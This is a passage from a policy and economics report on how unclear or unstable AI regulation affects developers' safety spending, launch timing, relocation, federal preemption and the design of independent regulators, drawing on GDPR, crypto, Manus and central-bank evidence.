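| 50 units | Buys 100, as before | 200 | 100 |
| 200 units | Buys 200 | 250 | 50 |
| 400 units | Stops using the AI | 425 if it complied | −125 |

A standard below what the market already provides changes nothing. A higher standard raises investment in safety up to about 262 units in this example, where using the AI is no longer worthwhile for a firm. If every firm reaches that point, the provider has no customers and leaves the market. The provider may also leave if a regulator audits its model and sets a standard that costs more to meet than the fees bring in. If the provider stays, an upstream standard of this kind never lowers total investment in safety, although firms may cut their own training when the provider does more.

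Economists disagree about whether weak standards are harmless. Tsoy notes that a weak standard could reduce safety investment in a similar model by Laufer and colleagues (2025), which has one provider and one firm. He attributes the difference between their result and his to their simpler treatment of costs and competition.

In Tsoy's model, accidents happen at random, but everyone knows the standard and enforcement is perfect. Its results are therefore about how strict the rule is and don't directly show how unclear enforcement affects safety spending. The model also leaves out catastrophic risks, the main concern of frontier safety laws.

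In the simplified example, uncertainty about the standard can raise or lower investment. Suppose the standard is equally likely to be 50 or 200 units, and the firm has to buy its data before it finds out which. It will buy 200 units if the penalty for falling short is above 100, but would have bought only 125 under a known standard of 125, the midpoint. If the possible standards are 50 and 400, the firm can't afford the higher one. It will stay at 100 units if the penalty is below 200 and stop using the AI if the penalty is higher. A known standard of 225, again the midpoint, would have kept it in the market and more than doubled its investment.

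*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models catastrophic risk from an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research that makes its models more capable. In the model, a regulator limits how much service customers lose and how long any new capability can be delayed. If full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, moving computing power from customers to safety research, most of it early on, reduces the chance to 51%. These numbers follow from Gan's assumptions and are not forecasts.

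Gan also finds that committing to a fixed share for safety before anyone knows how well the research will work loses little, unless the safety work also makes models more capable. A government could therefore set such a share early and keep it stable. But Gan, like Tsoy, takes the regulator's limits as given, so his model cannot show how a company would respond if it doubted them.

### What is known about AI companies' safety budgets

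No study seems to have directly examined how unclear enforcement affects AI companies' safety budgets, and the companies publish few of the figures such a study would need.

The best available figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that developers report how they divide their computing power. Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development between July 13 and 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The company plans to let independent evaluators check such figures.

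*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That total includes the cost of serving customers, so if the July week was typical, safety research used less than $600 million of computing power that quarter. Salaries would add to the amount spent on safety research.

Computing power is a useful measure of safety spending because lawyers and lobbyists use very little of it. But a company can decide for itself what counts as safety, and work that makes a model more reliable may also make it easier to sell. The share of computing power used for safety can also mislead when the total is growing quickly. If Anthropic's research computing grew fourfold in a year and the safety share fell by half, the amount of computing used for safety would still double.

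Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that in its filing to sell shares, Anthropic plays down its willingness to accept real costs for safety. A company has reason to sound like a normal business in such a filing and cautious in a safety report, so neither is a reliable substitute for figures on its safety spending.

A regulator could learn much more if developers published the same breakdown every quarter, with fixed definitions and separate figures for testing, security and legal costs. Developers that start reporting before New York's law and Illinois's audits take effect would provide a baseline. The same large developers face both laws, which leaves no obvious comparison group. But if the New York office published guidance on what it considers adequate, a change in testing budgets over the following months would be the first direct evidence of how clearer enforcement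 affects spending on testing.

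## Whether AI developers cut investment, delay launches or move abroad

Outsiders rarely see a developer's testing budget, but they notice when a company threatens to leave or launches a chatbot in London and not in Paris. Politicians and lobbyists therefore argue more about these reactions than about spending on safety. They often describe investment cuts, delayed launches and moves abroad all as "driving AI away", although a company can do any one of these without the others, and each harms the country to a different degree.

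### Five responses and how to tell them apart

A developer that dislikes a rule, or can't predict it, has five main options.

| Response | Data that would show it | What can look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling an investment | Abandoned permits and power connections, with no similar project elsewhere | A project that moved to another country |
| Postponing it | Later construction dates, then a catch-up | A shortage of chips or electricity |
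| Withholding a product from one market | Launch dates for the same product in each country | Missing translations or too few servers |
| Moving the legal seat | Company registers and tax filings | A move of the whole business |
| Moving people or computing capacity | Staff numbers by office, chip deliveries and power use by site | Growth abroad while the home business stays the same size |

When a developer delays a launch in one country, customers there lose some months of use, but the investment usually stays intact because the developer trains one model for the whole world. A company can also register in another country without moving any of its engineers. If it builds a data centre in Norway instead of Ohio, Ohio loses the jobs and tax revenue, but total investment stays the same. Cancelled and postponed investments look identical in the first year, so distinguishing them requires later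 data.

### Bargaining power after a data centre opens

Buildings are the hardest of these things to move, which gives a government power over their owners. In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon called this the "obsolescing bargain", because the good terms that a mining or oil company won before it invested tended not to last afterwards. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* applies the idea to AI in its chapter *AI's Political Impact*. Before construction, governments compete for the investment. India has announced a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign cloud providers and data-centre operators, and Uzbekistan offers tax exemptions and cheap electricity. After construction, the government can raise the agreed tax rate, renegotiate access to land or power, require the company to keep data in the country or, in extreme cases, seize the site. The bank's economists think companies fear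 these sudden changes rather than regulation itself, since companies routinely invest in heavily regulated places.

Suppose a data centre costs 100 to build and will earn 130 over its life, in today's money and after running costs. If the company closes it soon after opening, it can recover 40 by selling the chips or shipping them elsewhere. Before construction, the company would decide not to build if new rules would cost it more than 30. Once the site is running, the company would close it only if the remaining earnings fell below 40, so the government could impose rules costing up to 90 without causing it to close.

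Now suppose the government imposes a burden of 50 on every data centre. The existing site stays open, because 80 is more than 40. The company won't build a second one, because it would spend 100 to earn 80. Official statistics show no harm because no data centre has left the country, even though the country has lost sites that companies would otherwise have proposed.

The company will often move the second site abroad before it would cancel it. If a foreign site would cost the same and earn 115 without any such risk, the company will prefer it once it thinks the chance of the burden at home is above 30%. Without a foreign option, it would keep building at home until that chance reached 60%. A modest loss of credibility can therefore send future sites abroad without reducing the total number built.

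The government's leverage over the owner weakens over time because chips become outdated within a few years, and the owner can then decide not to refit the building. A country may also depend on the company as much as the company depends on its site. According to the World Bank chapter, switching AI providers is so costly for customers that a company's withdrawal is a credible threat even if unspoken.

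Investors may not yet take much account of this risk. The law firm Quinn Emanuel warns that financiers have paid less attention to a host government changing the rules later than to construction, power and chip supply, though the firm may hope to advise clients in disputes over such changes. Predictable regulation is also only one of the attractions for data centres that IFC's *Data Center and AI Investment in Emerging Markets* (2026), from the World Bank's private-investment arm, lists, along with reliable electricity, fibre connections, land and finance. Kenya and Nigeria are attracting more investment despite persistent problems with power and connectivity.

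AI safety rules create a narrower version of this risk, because the owner can rent the capacity to someone else unless a rule restricts every developer at once.

### Venture capital after the GDPR

Economists have studied the GDPR's effect on investment in more detail than that of almost any other technology law. The EU passed the regulation in April 2016 and began to enforce it in May 2018. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared funding for start-ups in Europe with funding for those in the United States and elsewhere. After enforcement began, the number of European deals fell by about 26% relative to American ones. The effect was strongest for companies that were new, relied on data or sold to consumers. *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment* (2021), by the same researchers, reports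 that the fall was largest in the first six months, although some effects lasted into 2019.

The effect was much smaller in the two years between the EU law's passage and its enforcement, perhaps because investors had the text but did not yet know what compliance would involve. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) explains that start-ups often rely on the compliance methods of large platforms, and many platforms announced their methods only around the day enforcement began. Courts had also not yet tested the law's general principles.

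In the 2025 study, European deals led by American investors fell by 20.6% in number and 13.2% in value, relative to deals in American start-ups. The falls for European investors were 13.0% and 4.5%, neither statistically significant. A start-up's compliance costs don't depend on who funds it, so the larger fall among American investors suggests that distant investors found the law harder to judge. Deals that combined American and European investors became about 37% more likely, mostly with a European investor in the lead. The Americans seem to have relied on partners who understood the local rules.

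Johnson (2023), in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, explains why such percentages are hard to interpret. The GDPR took effect across the EU on the same day, so any other economic trouble in Europe after May 2018 could look like an effect of the law. The United States is an imperfect comparison because capital moves freely between the two. If each side has 100 deals and investors move ten from Europe to America, Europe ends up with 90 and America with 110. Europe then appears to have lost 18% relative to America, although it lost only 10% and the total number of deals did not change. The comparison can also understate Europe's loss, because American start-ups with European customers must obey the GDPR and may have lost funding too.

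A revised version of the transatlantic study, by Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), addresses Johnson's first objection by comparing industries that depend heavily on data with industries that don't, on both sides of the Atlantic. This removes the effect of any shock that hit all European industries equally. Even so, funding rounds with American but no European investors fell by 19.2% in Europe's data-dependent industries. The revised study still can't show whether investors cancelled those deals or made others at home instead.

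Regulators also enforced the GDPR weakly at first. In surveys that Johnson cites, most firms said they were not yet compliant at the deadline. By September 2022, a public list showed 1,279 fines, most for €10,000 or less. Investors who pulled back in mid-2018 knew that the maximum fine was 4% of a company's worldwide revenue, but they had to guess how regulators would use it.

Some evidence suggests that activity moved as well as money. Johnson mentions a study that found clinical trials shifting from the EU to countries with weaker data protection. The GDPR also gives multinationals a reason to choose carefully which EU country to put their headquarters in, because that country's regulator becomes their main one.

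Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, attributes Europe's shortage of large technology companies to factors more basic than regulation, such as the United States' deeper capital markets and greater success in attracting foreign talent. Venture investment has averaged 0.2% of GDP a year in the EU over the past decade, compared with 0.7% in the United States. Europe also has about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, and Vinals Musquera and Brennen argue that many people blame regulation for this without considering Europe's smaller venture capital markets and fragmented legal systems. Bradford's argument is compatible with the GDPR studies, because a law can reduce investment in a market that was already small for other reasons.

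### AI products that reached Europe late

Google opened its chatbot Bard to users in the United States and Britain in March 2023, but not to users in the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator had raised privacy questions. Neither language nor distance explains the delay, since Britain was in the first group.

Apple provides an even clearer comparison. In June 2024 it announced that it would hold back its Apple Intelligence features in the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. American iPhone owners received the first features that October, and Europeans about five months later. Yet Europeans with Macs could use Apple Intelligence from October. The law's special obligations covered the iPhone's operating system but not the Mac's, so engineering problems probably don't explain the delay. This doesn't prove that the law made the delay necessary, since Apple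 was in dispute with the European Commission over it and may have wanted its customers to complain.

Meta paused the European launch of its AI assistant in June 2024, when the Irish regulator objected to Meta's plan to train models on users' public posts. The company launched a limited version in March 2025. Meta also withheld some Llama models that can interpret images, blaming unpredictable regulation.

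These delays are weak evidence about safety rules, because they concerned privacy and competition law and came before August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. They also don't show that Google, Apple or Meta spent less on developing AI. But a developer that expected long delays in several large markets would earn less from each new model, and might eventually train fewer. A government may want a safety rule to cause some delay, because that gives the developer time to finish testing. It should therefore record how much of the delay a company spent on tests and how much it spent waiting for an answer.

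### Threats to leave California

In August 2024 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, warned that SB 1047 would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that it would apply to any company doing business in the state, wherever it had its headquarters. Moving to another state would not have exempted OpenAI unless it also gave up its Californian customers. Elon Musk supported SB 1047, although he had announced that summer that he would move two of his companies to Texas over a California law about schools.

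The governor vetoed that bill but signed SB 53 a year later, and AI developers did not leave California in large numbers. OpenAI and Anthropic kept their headquarters in San Francisco. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 and, shortly before it took effect, published a compliance framework. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, California's attorney general announced that the company had committed to staying in the state.

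This does not prove that the warnings about SB 1047 were a bluff. SB 53 mainly requires disclosure, while SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and would have let the state sue over serious harm. Companies that tolerate SB 53 might still have left because of the stricter bill. They could also respond to SB 53 gradually by opening their next offices elsewhere. To detect that, a researcher would have to compare each company's hiring in California with its hiring in other states, and allow for California's high rents and wages.

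### Crypto companies during the SEC's enforcement campaign

Crypto companies often complained that American enforcement was driving them abroad. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, wrote few rules specifically for crypto and mostly sued companies one at a time under existing law. According to Cornerstone Research's *SEC Cryptocurrency Enforcement*, total penalties rose from $1.52 billion under Jay Clayton (chair from 2017 to 2020) to $6.05 billion under Gary Gensler (chair from 2021), and the median penalty rose from $300,000 to $1.29 million. The commissioners unanimously approved only 37% of the crypto cases under Gensler, down from 50% under Clayton, so companies had reason to think that a new majority might change the policy. The policy did change after President Trump returned to office, when the SEC "embraced crypto", according to the law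 firm White & Case (2026).

The best-known evidence of an exodus of crypto developers comes from the investment firm Electric Capital, which tracks where they live. *Developers Are Leaving the United States and Europe for Asia* (Squiffs, 2024) reports that North America's share of developers fell from 45% in 2015 to about 27% in 2022 and 23% in 2024. The share fell by about 2.6 percentage points a year up to 2022 and about 2 points a year after that, so the decline did not speed up in the last two years of Gensler's campaign. The falling share also doesn't show that anyone moved, because it would fall if more people in Asia took up the work. The United States still had more crypto developers than any other country, with 18.8% of the total, according to CryptoSlate's *Asia emerges as new crypto developer powerhouse, leaving US behind*.

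Some crypto companies expanded abroad without leaving the United States. Coinbase, the largest American crypto exchange, opened an exchange in Bermuda in May 2023 but kept its main business at home. Token issuers can move more cheaply than companies that depend on data centres, so if an exodus was hard to detect in crypto, one among frontier AI developers seems even less likely under similar enforcement.

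In August 2026, Crowdfund Insider's *Digital Asset Innovators Already Moving Offshore as Crypto Legislation, the CLARITY Act* reported an industry group's claim that, even after the SEC changed its approach, companies were still moving abroad because Congress had not passed a crypto law. Companies may distrust leniency that the next SEC chair could withdraw, which would support the case for rules that last. But an industry that wants a bill passed has a reason to warn of departures whatever the SEC does. The group's figure that about 88% of trading in 2025 took place on exchanges outside the United States doesn't show whether companies are leaving, because it measures where people trade rather than where companies employ their staff.

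### How China treated Manus's move to Singapore

Manus, a start-up built in China that makes AI agents for multi-step tasks, moved abroad, but the Chinese government still intervened in its sale to Meta. Caixin Global's *China Orders Reversal of Meta's $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026) reports that the American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in April 2025, and that Manus moved to Singapore in July under pressure from the United States. The move was therefore not simply an escape from Chinese regulation.

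Reports differ on how much of Manus moved. According to Fintech News Singapore (2026), the company relocated its headquarters and key staff. International Business Times UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal* reports that its legal seat moved while its development teams stayed in Beijing and Wuhan. Chinese officials call this kind of arrangement "Singapore washing".

Meta completed its purchase of Manus for about $2 billion in December 2025, and Chinese authorities opened a review the next month. In March 2026 they summoned two founders to Beijing and then barred them from leaving the country, according to a Reuters report cited by Quartz (2026). On April 27 China's main economic planning agency prohibited the purchase in a one-line statement (Associated Press, *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*, 2026). It ordered the companies to undo the deal. A lawyer quoted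 by Caixin Global argued that Manus's technology for learning users' preferences fell under Chinese export restrictions.

China still had power over Manus after the company registered in Singapore, because it could summon the founders and the technology came from China. As in the obsolescing bargain, the authorities acted after the owners had committed themselves, but their leverage came from people and technology instead of a building. They had less control over staff who had already left, since former Manus employees kept working at Meta's Singapore office.

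The order may have a larger effect on future companies. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* describes a "chilling effect" on Chinese founders who had hoped to use Singapore to raise foreign money. Some may now register abroad before they write any code, and a count of relocating companies would miss them. The case shows the limits of moving a company's legal seat, but it is weak evidence of how developers respond to safety rules, because China acted over control of technology and foreign ownership, not safety.

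### What record investment in 2026 can show

AI investment reached a record in 2026 despite unsettled rules in the United States and elsewhere. The World Bank chapter puts AI spending by the largest American cloud companies at roughly $600 billion, or about 2% of US GDP. That is more than double the share spent on telecommunications at the height of the late-1990s boom and about the same as the share spent on railroads in the 1860s.

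These figures rule out the claim that policy volatility has stopped companies from investing in AI, but they can't rule out a smaller effect. Suppose investment grows from 400 to 640 in a year but would have reached 720 under stable rules. Volatility would have reduced investment by 80, or a ninth, yet the published figures would show the same 60% growth as if it had had no effect.

Total spending might not fall even if some companies held back. When chips and electricity are scarce, another buyer can take what a hesitant company gives up. Policy volatility would then change who builds data centres and where, but not how many are built.

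A yearly spending total also doesn't show how long companies are willing to commit. World Bank economists expect firms that fear sudden rule changes to make shorter commitments, so a company might spend as much as before but rent computing power a year at a time instead of building a data centre.

The totals are even less informative about safety, because a developer could postpone a $50 million testing laboratory without visibly changing a $600 billion total.

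A fall in investment would be just as hard to interpret. American telecommunications companies raised their capital spending from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, partly because they believed internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. When the sector crashed in 2002, only 2.7% of fibre-optic lines were in use. If AI companies have overestimated demand in the same way, their spending could collapse just as a new safety law takes effect, and many people would blame the law.

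Comparing places with different rules would be more informative than looking at totals. A government could ask data-centre builders which sites they considered, when they rejected each one and why, and check the dates against the log of legal events. If applications fell in a state that suddenly changed its rules and rose in a similar neighbouring state, companies were probably moving their projects. If applications fell without rising elsewhere, then recovered once a court settled what the rules meant, companies had probably been waiting.

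## Choosing who makes the rules and who can reverse them

A president can revoke an executive order immediately, but repealing a federal statute takes both chambers of Congress and usually the president. A developer deciding whether to pay for a test facility therefore needs to know both what a rule requires and what kind of rule it is.

The political scientist George Tsebelis uses the term "veto player" for a person or body that must agree before a policy can change. In *Veto Players* (2002), he argues that a policy lasts longer when it has more veto players and when their views are further apart. A House, a Senate and a president from the same party may agree on a change almost as easily as one person would.

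### How many people it takes to undo a rule

| Legal form | Who must agree to undo it | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president | A day |
| Agency policy statement | The agency's leaders | Days or weeks |
| Agency rule | The agency's leaders, after consulting the public and giving reasons a court will accept | Usually a year or more |
| State statute | The state's legislature and usually its governor | Weeks or months |
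| Federal statute | The House, usually 60 of 100 senators, and the president | Often years, if it happens at all |

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act to make developers report their largest training runs and safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked it less than 15 months later, on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 to make the reports quarterly, but never finalized it.

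A finished rule would have been harder to remove. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 16 rules and found that agencies took about four years on average to complete one. Repeal follows the same steps, and since *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) courts have been able to reject a repeal that an agency doesn't justify. However, the Congressional Review Act lets Congress cancel a recent rule with simple majorities and the president's signature. Congress did this 16 times in Trump's first term, so a rule finished just before an election is much less secure than an older one.

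A government can also stop enforcing a rule without repealing it. In January 2025 the Commerce Department published limits on AI chip exports that companies would have to follow from May 15. On May 13 it announced that it would not enforce them. Under *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), American courts rarely order an agency to enforce a law. If only one official can enforce a statute, a president who controls that official can suspend the statute almost as easily as an executive order. A legislature that wants its rule to last should therefore give more than one body the power to enforce it.

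### How Washington can undo a state's promise

California can make its safety law hard for its own legislature to repeal, but it can't stop Congress from overriding that law. The president has less power than Congress to override state laws. His December 2025 order could not repeal any of them, so the task force it set up has to challenge them in court.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which dealt mainly with discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, was the only state law the order singled out, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the act on April 9, 2026, claiming that it compelled speech, burdened trade between states, was too vague and denied equal protection, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The Justice Department joined the suit later that month.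 On May 14, before any court had ruled, Colorado's governor signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports EPIC's complaint that the replacement dropped important safety and testing requirements.

The new law came five weeks after the lawsuit. The suit may not have caused the rewrite, since Colorado's politicians had their own doubts about the Act. But a developer that had already spent money preparing for the original requirements lost it either way.

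On July 1 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, voted 2–0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to override state law. At the end of November the statement was still a proposal, and the December 2025 order had not led to a court ruling against a state AI law.

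A developer faces all of these risks at once. Suppose that in any year a state has a 5% chance of repealing its own safety law, a court has a 5% chance of striking it down, and Congress has a 15% chance of overriding it. If the risks are independent, the law has a 77% chance of lasting one year and a 59% chance of lasting two. Making repeal impossible would raise the one-year chance only to 81%, and the developer in the test-facility example needed 89% before it would build. The state can't reach 89% by itself, because most of the risk comes from Congress.

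### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

The Great American AI Act, the Obernolte–Trahan draft of June 2026, would have imposed federal duties on developers in exchange for suspending state ones. According to the Office of Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, would have run the new system with $100 million a year, up from $15 million now. It could also have paid technical experts more than the normal federal salary scale allows. State attorneys general would have shared enforcement with the federal government, so an inactive administration could not have stopped enforcement by itself.

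Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework so far but opposed passing it as written. The draft would have pre-empted for three years any state law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. No earlier pre-emption law had used that phrase, so nobody could predict how broadly courts would read it. Bullock would have accepted a one-for-one replacement of state audits, transparency duties and incident reports with federal ones.

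In July the two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The word "new" could make it unclear whether the clause covers existing laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at existing statutes such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law. But *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, describes it as stopping states from passing new laws. Whether a developer still has to prepare for Illinois's 2028 audits may depend on which reading a court adopts.

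LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), showed the bill waiting in committee after its introduction on July 23. It will lapse in early January, when the current Congress ends. Smith notes that Democrats will then hold both chambers, while a Republican president keeps the veto. Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published her own principles in October, which include federal testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Divided government makes any new statute less likely to pass, but would also make it harder to repeal.

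Trahan has already proposed a major change. On November 19 she called for "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place, Broadband Breakfast reports. A ceiling would stop states from adding any requirements of their own.

Whether a federal audit law sets a ceiling or a floor for state rules determines which policy risk it reduces. Suppose Congress has a 10% chance of repealing a federal audit duty within two years, and a state has a 20% chance of repealing its own. If the federal law is a ceiling that displaces the state's law, the duty has a 90% chance of surviving. If it is a floor that leaves the state's law in force, the duty ends only if both governments repeal it, so it has a 98% chance of surviving if their decisions are independent. A floor therefore gives companies more reason to invest in audits and test facilities.

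But a floor also exposes companies to sudden tightening. If ten states each have a 5% chance of adding a stricter duty in a given year, the chance that at least one will is 40%. A ceiling removes that risk for as long as Congress keeps it. Congress could get much of the benefit of both by setting a floor and requiring states to give a year's notice before a stricter duty takes effect. It would also have to say who decides whether a state law is stricter, since a law can require faster incident reports but weaker audits than the federal floor.

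State governments also have less capacity to write detailed rules. Bullock notes that Illinois's law requires audits that follow "generally accepted" standards but doesn't explicitly authorize any agency to define them. Auditors paid by the companies they check could then compete to be the least demanding. He proposes letting a federal agency license auditors and set minimum standards, though he doubts that the current Commerce Secretary would make this a priority. Developers would then have to predict what the agency will require as well as what the statute will.

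### Why a government might give up control

Economists and political scientists have given good reasons for politicians to hand power to someone they can't control, though politicians rarely do so. The political scientist Giandomenico Majone argued in *Temporal Consistency and Policy Credibility* (1996) that elected governments find long-term promises hard to keep because each one answers to the next election and can't bind its successor. In later work he argued that a government delegating to save time should choose an agent who shares its views, but one that wants people to believe its promises should choose an agent who doesn't, because an agent with the same views would face the same temptation to break them.

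A central bank can briefly raise output by creating more inflation than people expect. People know this, so they expect higher inflation, and the economy gets the inflation without the extra output. In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985), Kenneth Rogoff proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does, and worked out how large that difference should be.

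A simplified version of his model has a society that dislikes inflation and missed output targets equally. Its loss is the square of inflation plus the square of the distance from the target. The central banker instead gives output a weight *w*. If the target is one unit above normal output and shocks have a variance of one, average inflation equals *w*, and a fraction 1 ÷ (1 + *w*) of each shock reaches output. Leaving out the cost of the unreachable target, which is the same for every banker, society's average loss is

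*w*² + (1 + *w*²) ÷ (1 + *w*)²

| Central banker's weight on output (*w*) | Average inflation | Share of a shock that reaches output | Society's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as society) | 1 | 50% | 1.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 77% | 0.73 |
| 0 (cares only about inflation) | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |

The best choice is a central banker who is firmer on inflation than society is but still responds to economic shocks. By the same reasoning, an AI regulator should be more reluctant than the legislature to relax an audit requirement once companies have paid to meet it, but should still update the requirement when AI models change.

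Rogoff's method works because everyone knows which way the government is tempted. With AI rules, a government may be tempted either to loosen them or to tighten them, so appointing the most safety-minded official available would reduce the fear of repeal but increase the fear of sudden tightening. The legislature should look for someone who strongly prefers to give notice and reasons, whether the rules are being loosened or tightened.

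Brian Levy and Pablo Spiller put less weight on the choice of person. In *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment* (1994), they compared telephone regulation in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. They found that private investment could do well under very different kinds of regulation, provided that there were limits on what the regulator could decide, limits on changing the regulatory system, and institutions, usually courts, that enforced both.

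In the 1960s Jamaica set up an American-style commission with broad discretion over telephone prices, and investment suffered. In the late 1980s it gave the telephone company a long licence that guaranteed a return on equity of 17.5% to 20%, which courts could enforce, and investment recovered. Investors trusted this contract more than a commission that had the form of an independent agency. But the contract was rigid, and a government that expects AI models to change every few months would find it very hard to regulate them under a 25-year licence.

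### What happened where governments tried it

Central banks provide the best-known evidence. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993). From 1955 to 1988, average inflation was about 3% a year in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and 7.6% in New Zealand and 8.5% in Spain, which had some of the least independent. Alesina and Summers found no link between independence and growth or unemployment, so countries seemed to get lower inflation without losing output or jobs.

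The economist Adam Posen objected that both low inflation and independent central banks may result from strong public or financial opposition to inflation. If so, a government that copied the German law without similar opposition at home might not reduce inflation much. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks* (1992), by Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti, gives this view some support. Across 72 countries, it found that legal independence was associated with lower inflation in rich countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, a better predictor of inflation was how often the central bank's governor was replaced, which in Argentina was almost every year on average.

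Utilities are a closer parallel to AI because they make large sunk investments under a regulator's oversight. In *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions* (2004), José Luis Guasch examined more than 1,000 Latin American infrastructure contracts. The parties later renegotiated 17% of the contracts awarded when a regulator already existed, compared with 61% of those awarded without one. Companies asked for most of these renegotiations, so the figures measure how stable the contracts were more than how well they protected companies from governments.

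In a 2006 paper, John Cubbin and Jon Stern studied electricity investment in 28 developing countries between 1980 and 2001. Countries with a regulatory law and a better-designed regulator had more generating capacity per person, after allowing for privatisation and competition. The effect kept growing for more than ten years as regulators built a reputation. A new AI agency should therefore not expect companies to trust it in its first year, even with a good statute.

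Inflation and the number of power stations are also much easier to measure than the number of catastrophes prevented. The public can see when a central bank misses its inflation target, but an AI regulator could be far too lenient for years without anyone noticing. The evidence from central banks therefore supports delegating tasks with checkable results, such as licensing auditors or publishing test standards, more strongly than it supports delegating every decision about AI safety.

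### What independence needs in practice

An agency is independent in practice only if its leaders can displease politicians without losing their jobs, funding or staff. The table compares strong versions of five safeguards with the arrangements for the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post the FRONTIER Act would create to supervise frontier developers, and the EU's AI Office, which already supervises them.

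| Safeguard | A strong version | FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal protection | Federal Reserve governors, whom the president can dismiss only for cause | None | None of its own |
| Term length | 14 years for Federal Reserve governors | None set | None set |
| Budget | The Federal Reserve pays its costs from its own income | No funding authorised, limited fees | Part of the Commission's budget |
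| Technical staff | Power to hire specialists at market pay | No special hiring power | Specialists on Commission contracts |
| Published grounds for political override | UK Treasury can direct the Bank of England only in "extreme economic circumstances" | None set | None set |

The British override is a useful model because it allows for the possibility that an elected government may sometimes need to intervene. The Treasury has to issue a formal order, which lapses after 28 days unless both houses of Parliament approve it. An AI law could let a minister overrule the regulator on stated grounds, such as a war, and require the minister to publish the reasons. Companies would then know that a minister who had published no reasons had not overruled the regulator.

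One missing safeguard can make the others ineffective. Congress funded the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau through the Federal Reserve so that politicians could not cut off its money, and the Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in 2024. But in February 2025 the bureau's acting director, whom the president had chosen, declined to request the next payment.

The FRONTIER Act would give a weak office a lot of work. The Under Secretary would have to write three sets of rules within 180 days, license auditors, and receive every incident report and unredacted safety framework. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that a single line in the bill's definitions creates the post, with no Senate confirmation. It also notes that the bill drops the earlier draft's $100 million a year and special hiring powers and never mentions CAISI. The bill's sponsors could still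 add all of these. As introduced, the bill would place long-lasting statutory duties on developers but let someone the Commerce Secretary could replace at any time decide much of what those duties require.

### What *Trump v. Slaughter* leaves of removal protection

For ninety years, *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) let Congress forbid the president to fire members of the FTC without cause. In March 2025, President Trump fired the commission's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that keeping them would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and didn't accuse them of neglecting their duties.

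The Supreme Court ruled for the president in *Trump v. Slaughter* on June 29, 2026, by 6 votes to 3, and overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, who can answer to voters for its use only if he can dismiss the people who use it for him. The FTC writes binding rules, investigates companies and sues them, and the Court treated all of this as executive power. The dissenting justices replied that the Constitution never mentions a power to remove officials and that the decision upset more than a century of practice.

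According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the president can now probably remove the members of dozens of commissions at will. The same would almost certainly be true of an AI regulator that wrote rules, licensed auditors or fined developers.

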